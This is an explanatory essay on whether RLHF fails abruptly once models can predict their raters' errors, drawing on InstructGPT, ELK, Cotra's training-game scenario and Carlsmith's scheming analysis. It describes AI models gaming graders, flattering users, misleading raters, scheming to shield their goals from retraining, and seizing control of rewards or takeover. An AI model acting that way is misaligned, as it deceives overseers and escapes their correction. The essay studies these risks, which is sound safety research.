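# Does human feedback fail suddenly once AI models can predict their evaluators?

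## How feedback from raters trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT in 2022, and most developers of chat models have since adopted some version of it. Because RLHF rewards whatever the evaluators believe to be good work, it also rewards work that only looks good to them. According to the threshold argument, this flaw becomes serious once a model can predict what its evaluators believe and what they miss, because from then on training teaches the model to satisfy them rather than to do the task.

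### The training pipeline

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, a gambling-law deadline and the 2009 calendar. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

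*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe for that further training, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for GPT-3 to learn to imitate. The contractors then acted as raters, people whose judgements feed into training. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs. Ranking suits tasks of this kind because people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write down a rule for what makes an answer good.

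Raters are too slow and too expensive to judge every output in a long training run, so the team trained a second network, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt *x* and an output *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts the network until the difference between two scores matches the odds that a rater would prefer one output to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

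When one output scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose it about 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. Two raters agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. In a side experiment, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by raters whose comparisons were in their training data, and 70% of choices by other raters. So a fairly small network could predict a rater's choice about as well as a second rater could. But the reward model is separate from the model being trained, and its accuracy doesn't show what that model has learned about its raters.

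In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a new set of prompts (31,000 in this case), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Raters don't label anything during this stage. Developers can then repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs, fitting a new reward model and training again.

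### The objective

Written as a formula, the reinforcement learning stage looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \big)$$

The policy, π, is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output. *D* is the set of training prompts. 𝔼 is an average over prompts from *D* and outputs that the policy writes, so the first term is the average score. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π<sub>ref</sub>, the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures this movement as the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*). It is zero when the two models give every output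 the same probability, and large when the policy favours outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. The developers choose β, which sets the size of the penalty per unit of KL divergence.

The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation. Lambert describes policies that learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scored them highly, and the more common case of long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. A high β keeps the policy close to the original model, which already wrote sensible text, while a low β lets the policy move further from it to raise the score.

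How strongly β matters is visible in the exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course based on the textbook, derives from the objective:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. *Z*(*x*) only rescales the results so that they add up to one. An output with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score.

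### Good and judged good

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a report on a drug trial. According to the report, the drug lowered blood pressure in patients over sixty and did nothing for anyone else. One summary is clumsy but accurate. Another is fluent and confident, but says only that the drug lowers blood pressure. A rater with a few minutes for the job reads both, skims the report, misses the table that splits patients by age, and picks the fluent summary. The clumsy summary is better, but the reward model is trained only on the rater's judgement that the fluent one is.

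Suppose further that raters make this choice often enough for the reward model to score the fluent summary one point higher, and that the reference model writes the accurate version nine times as often as the fluent one. If these are the only two options, the exact solution produces the wrong summary 23% of the time with β at 1, 45% with β at 0.5, and 94% with β at 0.2. Real training stops short of the exact solution but moves in the same direction. If the raters had checked the table, training would have pushed the wrong summary's share toward zero instead. Accuracy affects the objective only through *r*, and only to the extent that raters notice it.

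This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

RLHF works because the answers raters prefer are usually also better answers. Raters in the InstructGPT project preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. InstructGPT's answers were also more accurate. On tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only information from the source, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, against 41% for GPT-3. Training on approval therefore also made the model considerably more honest. But the training signal was not quite what the developers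 wanted. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since those were what the team really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

### Who or what does the grading in 2026

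Contractors who rank outputs are now only one of several sources of the training score. Cost is an obvious reason. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. An early example of this shift was Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a language model, rather than a person, decides which of two answers better fits a written principle. In this report, "grader" means whatever produces the training score, and "rater" refers only to people.

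For some tasks, developers can grade answers without relying on judgement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the standard arrangement for mathematics and programming, in which a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against a set of tests. This kind of grader is called a verifier. Verifiers are less susceptible to flattery than people, but a set of tests is still only a proxy for working software. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert notes that models now exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

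Open-ended work has no answer key, so in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to medicine and science by giving an AI judge a list of written criteria for each prompt. Their best version improved results on a medical benchmark by up to 31% compared with using a judge that simply rated each answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such a list produces a score. Each criterion has a weight, positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. The judge answers yes or no to each, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

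A rubric for the drug trial summary might include 5 points for stating the main finding, 2 for staying under 150 words and −3 for any claim that the report does not support. The fluent summary earns 10 out of 10 if the judge overlooks the missing age limit, and 7 if the judge catches only the unsupported claim. The rubric makes the standard explicit, but the judge, whether a person or a model, still has to notice the error. Some criteria also leave more room for judgment than others. One rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a museum exhibit, requires exactly five artifacts, which anyone can count, but also "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which depends on whether the judge approves of the result.

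Two technical reports from Chinese developers show how these methods are used in practice. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, trained reward models and language models acting as judges, on the grounds that rules cover only what a rule can express, reward models are easier to exploit through superficial patterns, and AI judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with the model being trained, which grades outputs against written criteria with only a small amount of human annotation. The model then doesn't have to infer its grader's standards from the outside, because the same network applies them.

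People still write or approve the criteria and choose the tests, and Lambert reports that companies still regard human preference data as a serious competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent and biased. This difference matters for the threshold argument because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a policy can learn an error that recurs in every score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that most research on rubrics uses a single judge model and treats the choice as a fixed detail. Whatever that judge misses, it is therefore likely to miss for the whole run.

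Some developers have also dropped the KL penalty. The GLM-5 team removed it from their reasoning stage to speed up learning, and Lambert lists several other 2026 agent-training recipes without it. In one that he worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero. He argues that policies need less restraint when verifiers replace reward models, because verifiers are much less likely to reward the wrong thing. He also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that even without the penalty, reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions to a new task that stay close to the starting model. But this tendency is not an enforced limit, and it is less reassuring when the grader is an AI judge with a rubric than when it is a proof checker.

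### Gradual and sudden failure

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because the model had learned to please users. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it endorsed almost anything users said, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert writes that the usual benchmarks had looked good and that test users had preferred the new version, although some expert testers said it felt off.

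The remedy came quickly, probably because flattery on that scale is easy to see. An age limit missing from a summary is harder to notice, because someone has to check the summary against the trial report. If models gradually learn to exploit the difference between what is good and what is judged to be good, developers will see minor cases first and can collect new comparisons, repair the grader and train again. If models start doing this suddenly, on reaching some level of ability, there may be no minor cases to learn from, and developers may not be able to correct the model in time.

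## The threshold argument, premise by premise

The threshold argument draws on several texts from between 2015 and 2023, none of which sets it out in full. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Raters err in regular, predictable ways.
2. A capable enough model learns to predict those errors.
3. Wherever good work differs from work that raters approve of, training rewards the approved work.
4. The model therefore comes to aim at approval, and it carries that aim into new situations.
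5. The change is concentrated at the point where the model of the rater, meaning what the trained model has learned about how its raters will judge, becomes accurate.

Premises 1 to 4 make up the direction claim, that training on approval favours satisfying the rater wherever that differs from doing the task. Premise 5 adds the sharpness claim, that satisfying the rater takes over abruptly at some level of ability or training.

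### An example: code that passes review

Suppose a company trains a model to write banking software. Human reviewers score each program out of ten, and training makes high-scoring code more likely. The reviewers catch 90% of security flaws overall, but only 5% of flaws that depend on timing. For example, if two withdrawals from one account arrive at the same instant, the program might check both against the full balance and approve both. Timing flaws are a blind spot, meaning a kind of case in which a rater predictably approves of worse work. The reviewers' errors therefore follow a pattern, as premise 1 requires.

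The usual protection is a lock, which makes one withdrawal wait for the other. Locks slow a program down and make it harder to read, so the reviewers give a program with a lock 8 points. A program without one gets 9 if they overlook the flaw and 2 if they notice it. Suppose the same scores apply to other protections. If the reviewers notice a flaw with probability *p*, leaving out a protection earns an average of

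$$9(1-p) + 2p = 9 - 7p$$

This beats 8 only if *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%.

A model that can't tell which flaws the reviewers will overlook gets caught 90% of the time when it cuts corners. Cutting corners therefore earns it 2.7 points on average, so it does best by writing secure code. Once it has learned which flaws they overlook (premise 2), it can leave out only the locks and earn 8.65 for those programs instead of 8. The reviewers are then unintentionally scoring vulnerable code higher than secure code (premise 3).

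So far, the model may have learned only a habit of leaving out locks. According to premise 4, it learns to write whatever its reviewers will pass. These would lead to different behavior if the company hired a specialist in timing flaws. A model with the habit would keep leaving out locks and lose points until training corrected it, while a model that aims for approval would start adding locks and cut corners elsewhere. It would also have no reason to add protections to code that nobody will review.

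Premise 5 is about when this begins. A model that leaves out a protection because it predicts that reviewers will miss the flaw must be right more than six times in seven to benefit on average. Its code could stay secure while the accuracy of these predictions rises from 50% to 80%, then become less secure at around 86%. But software has many kinds of flaws, and the model might learn about them one at a time. Each kind would then have its own small threshold, and overall security would decline gradually.

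### Errors that are worth learning

Premises 1 and 2 both appear in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model can learn regular errors, unlike random ones, and so predict the raters better. The best explanation of the raters' answers is therefore a psychological one that includes their mistakes. Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment, not about any particular AI, so he would expect it to hold for any good enough predictor.

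*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) discusses what item 20 means. Tyre, who says he doesn't understand the item, asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic and not just a little wasteful. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answers that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests ratings that are nearly right, whereas he thinks they are spectacularly far from what people want in many situations. An approximation that is slightly off everywhere does little harm, because whatever scores highest on it is still close to the best. It is dangerous when it is badly wrong in some regions but scores there stay high, since a strong optimizer will move toward those regions.

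Premise 1 doesn't need extreme situations, although Yudkowsky's conclusion that maximizing ratings is lethal probably does. Tyre describes how, at twenty, he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day and drifted towards lighter books. Light books are ordinary, but page count was an imperfect measure, so he got little of what he cared about. The missing locks are a similar case, since two withdrawals at once are nothing unusual.

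Wentworth's evidence of rater error comes mainly from research on happiness. People's reports of how happy they are during an activity agree poorly with their predictions beforehand and their memories afterwards. In his illustration, queues take up 95% of a day at a theme park but about 30% of the memory of it. People make these errors about their own lives, which suggests that giving raters more time would not remove every error. But these errors are weak evidence about how often a reviewer misses a flaw in a program, because someone else can check whether the flaw exists.

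### Reasoning about people and reasoning as they do

A model could learn its raters' errors, but it could also learn the task that the raters had in mind. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, described both possibilities in a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*. He imagined two systems for labelling videos. One predicts which label a person would choose, while the other connects videos with descriptions in roughly the way a person's mind does. The two agree on ordinary videos, but they can disagree on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. The first system may predict that a person would take the money, and so answer "apple". The second would not give that answer, because the video shows only text.

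If the system that predicts people did the scoring, a powerful enough search for the most apple-like video would find bribes of this kind. Christiano thought that the system training finds depends partly on how it searches. A search for the simplest program would tend to produce a system that reasons about people, while a search for the smallest circuit would tend to produce one that reasons as people do. In this early version of the argument, premise 2 is a possibility, and its likelihood depends on the details of machine learning.

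*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the distinction into a research problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor network forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not forecast what the camera will show afterwards. Developers could therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

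People can supply correct training answers only for cases they understand, and two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal information into human terms and reports what is true. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that. Their answers differ only when a plan is too sophisticated for people to follow, which is when the developers most need the truth.

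Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each use a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space. The person's network has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates in the predictor's network and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator feeds only the video and the actions into the person's network and infers the rest, so its answer doesn't use the predictor's information about the tampering.

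If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator doesn't, so training favours the human simulator. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters score equally well, so the data doesn't favour the truthful one. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside because they see plausible ways to reduce them and think the problem is hard enough without them.

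In one proposed remedy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, and training penalizes it. But a reporter that simulates a more diligent observer, who checks all 100, would score perfectly in training and still fail on a plan that no person could understand. Better labels leave fewer cases where the reporter is wrong, but training still rewards the model for predicting whoever does the labelling.

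Other attempts to favour the direct translator met similar counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change more when the predictor's internal state changes, since a reporter that uses only the video would ignore much of that state. However, a human simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would vary more without being more truthful. These worst-case arguments establish that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues write that it is "not obvious" which reporter training would find.

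### What raters pay for

Premise 3 is the hardest to dispute because it is close to a definition. When the reward is the rating, a model that pursues high ratings gets at least as much reward as one that pursues anything else. According to item 18 of MIRI's list, a high score is not reliable proof of good work even when raters are careful, because a capable AI could also get one by deceiving, corrupting or replacing them. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra treats such tampering as more speculative than milder ways of appealing to human biases.

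But premise 3 leaves open how often good work and approved work differ. Tyre points out that RLHF rewards a mixture of doing what looks good and doing what is good. The model's motives should therefore include some desire to do what is good, which would count against ruthless plans. In the banking example, the reviewers' scores favour secure code for nearly every kind of flaw, and the reward for leaving out a lock is only 0.65 points.

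Tyre also asks whether the problem would disappear if raters knew everything. Wentworth answers that it roughly would. Good work and approved work would then coincide throughout training, so the reward would no longer favour models that aim for approval, though it would not rule them out. A model that wants happy people and a model that wants ratings that indicate happy people would behave identically in training, so which one emerged would depend on something else, such as which aim is simpler. Tyre suggests a more modest standard, in which raters know everything that the model knows. Wentworth thinks this might be enough to make ratings safe, but he worries that training would select against thinking about side effects that people would dislike. If the model never considered those effects, raters could not learn about them by reading its thoughts.

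### From reward to aim

Premise 4 moves from what training rewards to what the model is trying to do. Wentworth defends it by distinguishing the concepts a model uses to understand the world from the concept it uses as a target when it plans. He expects a capable model to have something like the human concept of happiness, which it could learn without any ratings. But he doesn't expect training on ratings to make that concept the target. Whenever ratings and happiness diverge, the model gets more reward by pursuing high ratings, so he thinks it will end up aiming at its own concept of the rating process.

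The consequences depend on what this concept refers to, and Wentworth gives some deliberately crude examples. If it refers to a hypothetical person's verdict on a few snapshots of the world, the model perfects what the snapshots show and neglects everything else. If it refers to the actual raters, the model locks them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button for them. If it refers to the database of ratings, the model takes over the software and enters the ratings itself.

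Tyre objects that training would heavily penalize all this, perhaps in simulations built by developers. Wentworth replies that a model with a detailed picture of its training would know about the simulations too. Inside one, it would predict that seizing the simulated raters would bring a bad score from the real ones, so it would refrain. Once deployed, it would predict that seizing the real raters would bring excellent scores. The model doesn't need to plan ahead or intend to deceive anyone, but it does need situational awareness, which means knowing that it is a model in training, who judges it, and how.

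Item 20 of MIRI's list is often the starting point for this argument, but Yudkowsky, who wrote it, doesn't accept premise 4 in this form. In item 16, he argues that training hard on an exact objective does not produce a model that pursues that objective. His main evidence is human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly don't pursue that as a goal. Item 20 is a conditional claim that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized what raters reward would kill them. Wentworth notes that Yudkowsky expects the AI to end up with some alien aim instead. Wentworth also describes a more hopeful view, which he attributes to the researcher Alex Turner, that a model might fail to adopt the rating process as its target and end up pursuing what its developers intended.

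Tyre finds some support for this hope in evolution, which didn't make people care about genetic fitness but did make them care about status. They now pursue it through careers that didn't exist when the drive evolved. Tyre admits that he may have picked this example to fit an outcome he already knew. If it holds, though, selection can create a lasting aim for something that merely correlated with what was being selected. By analogy, a programmer model might come to care about secure code because secure code usually scored well. It might also come to care about something that nobody wanted, so evidence against premise 4 isn't necessarily reassuring.

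### Tyre's account of timing

Tyre's deeper doubt is about the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, he suggests, the model has no clear picture of the rating process. Its motives form gradually as it learns that particular things are good or bad and generalizes from them, with partial success. "Don't hurt the humans" is easier to learn than a detailed theory of how the raters work, so it has more influence at this stage, though Tyre concedes that it may seem easier only to a human. Later, the model may learn the detailed theory. Training would then strengthen whatever in the model follows that theory and weaken competing impulses. Tyre asks whether any of the earlier, simpler motives would remain when developers deploy the model.

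Even if something is left, it might not protect anyone. The model could avoid everything that training specifically penalized and choose the next most effective way to get high ratings. To prevent this, the model has to generalize from the examples it has seen, and Tyre runs into a dilemma here because it can generalize too little or too far. Suppose training teaches a model that it is bad to stab people, shoot them or freeze them. The intended lesson is that violating people's bodily autonomy is bad. A model that generalizes too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but still see a birch-handled knife as a good option. A model that generalizes too far learns that these are the things raters mark down, which explains every example, including those where the raters were wrong. After that, every example strengthens the aim of satisfying the raters, even when they judge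 correctly.

Safety therefore depends on the model generalizing far enough to learn the principle, but not so far that it learns the process that produced the ratings. The bank's reviewers want their scores to teach the model not to write code that attackers can exploit. Learning to avoid one mistake in one programming language would be too narrow, and learning to avoid only the flaws that reviewers will notice would be too broad. The overly broad lesson nevertheless fits the scores better than the one the reviewers want.

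Tyre tries treating each reward as evidence about which of these readings is right. Both readings predict the score when raters judge correctly, but only the reading that refers to the raters predicts it when they err. The evidence therefore never favours the simpler moral reading, and with enough of it the other reading becomes more probable. Tyre follows this reasoning but still finds it intuitively unconvincing. It is open to doubt because reaching that point may take a lot of evidence if errors are rare, and because training adjusts a network that already has dispositions rather than weighing hypotheses from scratch.

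Tyre also considers whether a model might protect its early motives. Someone who cares about other people would normally refuse a drug that removed that concern. Likewise, a model that understood its training might go along with the raters' errors so that training didn't change its motives, then act on those motives after deployment. In his example, the motives are a mixture of gaming the ratings and not hurting people. He calls the scenario bizarre, but it illustrates that a model may seek approval in training partly because of other aims.

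Wentworth answers that Tyre's intuitions come from watching humans, who are a mix of built-in urges and general reasoning. He argues that an AI is general mostly to the extent that it models the world and searches for actions that achieve a goal. If it becomes powerful during training and training continues, urges will probably influence it less than they influence people. If it becomes powerful only after deployment, for instance because someone finds better prompts for an agent, more of those urges may remain. Tyre objects that GPT-4 was already fairly general and probably worked more like a collection of overlapping heuristics. He tentatively accepts that no such heuristics would remain in the limit of training, unless the model lacked the computing capacity to do without them.

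### Who defends a sudden change

Tyre's account describes the order of events but not how quickly they happen. The simple dispositions could give way one after another over most of a training run, and neither he nor Wentworth argues that they would all give way at the same time.

Christiano and colleagues come closer to premise 5. They warn that any method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people "may break down very rapidly" as AI becomes superhuman in key areas, perhaps without clear warning. They offer this as a reason to look for methods that work in the worst case, not as a forecast. Their human simulator also illustrates how a failure could look sudden without a sudden change in the model's aims. From the beginning, it reports what people would believe, and its answers are right until the plans grow too complicated for people to follow.

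Item 15 of MIRI's list predicts more broadly that fast gains in capability will break many of the conditions that alignment depends on at about the same time. Yudkowsky's precedent is again human evolution. People kept serving their genes' interests after they took up farming, and stopped much later, when contraception and other new technology arrived in one quick burst. On this view, an AI's better model of its rater would be one of many changes that happen together. But the failures would be sudden because capability rose quickly, so a slower rise would spread them out.

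Few authors, then, defend premise 5 outright. Anyone who does would need to explain why a model that gets steadily better at predicting raters would change its behaviour all at once rather than one rater blind spot at a time.

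## What it means to play the training game

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a scenario on Cold Takes that combines premises 2 to 4 of the threshold argument. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research at a computer, as a human scientist would. The training follows the usual stages, but the reinforcement learning covers tasks from chess to business advice, and Magma rewards Alex largely for how good its work looks to people. Cotra calls this "human feedback on diverse tasks".

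Alex comes to understand how Magma trains it and finds that it can get more reward by looking good than by being honest. It then starts what Cotra calls "playing the training game", making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people who reward it and knowingly disregarding their intentions whenever these conflict with getting more reward.

The scenario rests on three assumptions:

1. Magma races forward. It trains the most powerful models it can and doesn't pause before they could defeat humanity.
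2. Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far enough to produce models that can advance science on their own.
3. Magma makes only a naive safety effort. It corrects bad behaviour in everyday situations but takes only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

If all three assumptions hold, Cotra considers an AI takeover more likely than not. She finds the second plausible, but adopts the other two only to work out what would happen if nobody took special care.

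### From game characters to English majors

Cotra describes situational awareness as a spectrum. Computer-controlled video game characters are at the bottom and show no sign of knowing about a world outside the game. GPT-3, with the right prompt, could state that OpenAI had trained it, but it couldn't reliably predict text about its own architecture and training. A laboratory mouse may recognize that people control its surroundings without understanding what an experiment is. A dog can learn that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren draw subtler conclusions about their teachers. Cotra expects Alex to become at least as aware as an English major who knows how a professor's political biases affect essay grades.

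Alex could learn about its training from many sources besides the ratings. Magma would probably tell Alex that it is a model in training, because knowing this makes it a better assistant. A model that can automate machine learning research also has to understand reward signals and the software people use to enter ratings.

With this knowledge, Alex can recognize cases where honesty would lower its reward. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding or softening the discovery. Her more ordinary examples include flattery and quick fixes that cause problems later. Alex might make Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day, and people might not notice that it had also become more exposed to rare but expensive shortages.

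This spectrum has no point where a model would suddenly start to behave differently. In an exchange with a commenter, Cotra wrote that awareness would probably come early, that pressure to reason about reward would start once a model could do so, and that a single clear objective would probably form later. Her scenario therefore supports the direction claim much more than the sharpness claim.

The harm in her story does arrive quickly, but for a different reason. While Magma controls Alex, playing the game mostly means telling white lies and neglecting whatever people can't easily see. Cotra compares this to what employees, advertisers and politicians do all the time. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex or more, research speeds up, and people lose track of what the copies are doing. Eventually, Alex can expect more reward from seizing control of the rewards than from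 continuing to please people. It may want the same thing as before, but it now has better opportunities. Cotra thinks a model with other aims would also have a reason to seize control, since people could otherwise keep retraining it.

### Why the obvious fixes leave the incentive in place

Magma would presumably try to stop Alex from misleading people. In the *Appendices* to her post, Cotra considers several ways to do this and argues that each changes how Alex can succeed at the training game without removing its incentive to play it.

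Magma could use better-informed raters. Alex might answer third graders' questions while sixth graders rate its honesty, then answer sixth graders' questions while ninth graders rate it, and so on. The hope is that Alex learns to expect a wiser judge every time. But Magma would eventually run out of wiser people, and Alex could still exploit whatever the best of them get wrong.

Magma could instead tell Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would. Cotra expects Alex would then act as ordinary people imagine such a person acting. Asking for justifications would work well in mathematics, where a proof is easy to check, but less well in economics or policy, where the argument people find most persuasive is often not the most accurate.

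More varied training and staged temptations would make Alex less certain about what it can get away with. But Alex is also likely to learn things that no human knows. If it found a software vulnerability that only such knowledge could reveal, it could be fairly sure nobody had planted it as a trap. And if Magma penalizes bad behaviour that it discovers later, Alex learns to avoid whatever people might eventually discover.

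Honesty could at best match playing the training game, and only if Magma eliminated every training situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would get more reward. Failing to do so doesn't guarantee that Alex will play the game. If these situations are rare and the gains small, training might settle on honesty and never find the strategy that scores slightly higher. Cotra replies that it would be "dangerous and brittle" to count on training being powerful enough to transform the world but imperfect in just the way that people need.

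Cotra describes evidence that would change her mind. For example, researchers might show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. If they could often predict how training would fall short of the highest reward, she would be more confident in a prediction that it would fall short by producing an honest model.

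### Five overlapping concepts

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a more exact definition of what he calls training-gaming. The model must understand the process that trains it and aim to do well on some part of that process, such as a rater's verdict or a reward model's score. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. Cotra's definition leaves it unclear whether a model is playing the training game if reward and human intent never conflict. Carlsmith says it is, because the model still has the same aim.

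Four other terms overlap with this one:

- Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy.
- Reward hacking is getting a high score by a route that the designers did not intend, with or without any awareness of the grader.
- Reward-seeking is letting behaviour depend on beliefs about what the grader rewards.
- Scheming is gaming the training in order to protect or advance some other goal. Carlsmith reserves the word for models that do this to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs.

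The following cases separate every pair of these concepts.

| Case | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Reward-seeking | Training game | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployed model that nobody is rating agrees with a user's mistake out of habit. | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| During training, a model stumbles on code that passes the tests without solving the task, and training reinforces it. | No | Yes | No | No | No |
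| A model keeps answers short because it believes the grader likes that, but follows its developers' intent wherever the grader would reward something else. | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A model leaves locks out of banking software because it knows that reviewers will miss the flaw. It wants only a high score. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model leaves out the same locks for a high score, so that training won't change its long-term goal before it has the power to pursue it. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

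The two models that leave out locks write identical code, so reviewers can't tell them apart by reading it. Carlsmith calls the model that values the score for its own sake a terminal training-gamer, and suggests that it would respond differently from the schemer to an honest test. If the bank truthfully offered full marks for a demonstration of how to get around its security, the terminal training-gamer would have every reason to provide one. The schemer would have a reason to hold back, because the bank would then close the gaps that the schemer aims to use.

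The schemer wants good scores because they might stop training from changing its goals, which is the reason Tyre considered. Carlsmith isn't sure this would work, since training could keep changing a model's goals even while it scored well. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat more capable than humans and trained with standard methods. This estimate covers only scheming. He considers playing the training game in general a plausible result of careless feedback.

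Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly close to "fitness-seeking", a family of motives, including reward-seeking, that centre on doing well in training and evaluations. Redwood considers fitness-seekers notably safer than schemers in many ways, but still a serious concern.

### Misleading raters without knowing about them

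Training can reward a model for misleading its raters even if the model knows nothing about them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses cases where raters see only part of what a model did, such as a log of its work. The raters form a belief about the rest and judge the work by how good they expect it to be.

Let *G* be the true value of everything that happened in one attempt at a task, and *G*<sub>obs</sub> the value that a rater would expect from the visible part. For a policy π, the averages of these are *J*(π) and *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π). With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF favours the policy with the highest *J*<sub>obs</sub>. Lang and colleagues split the rater's error into an overestimate and an underestimate:

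$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

Subtracting one from the other gives *G*<sub>obs</sub> − *G*, so the averages satisfy

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Switching from a policy that is best only by true value to one that is best only by approval raises *J*<sub>obs</sub> and lowers *J*, so the left side of the equation grows. The right side must grow too, which means that raters overestimate the work more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, because the policy gains approval while its work looks better than it is. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, because the policy gives up true value to make a better impression. They prove that a policy that is best by approval but not by true value must show at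 least one of the two, provided that the same events always produce the same observations.

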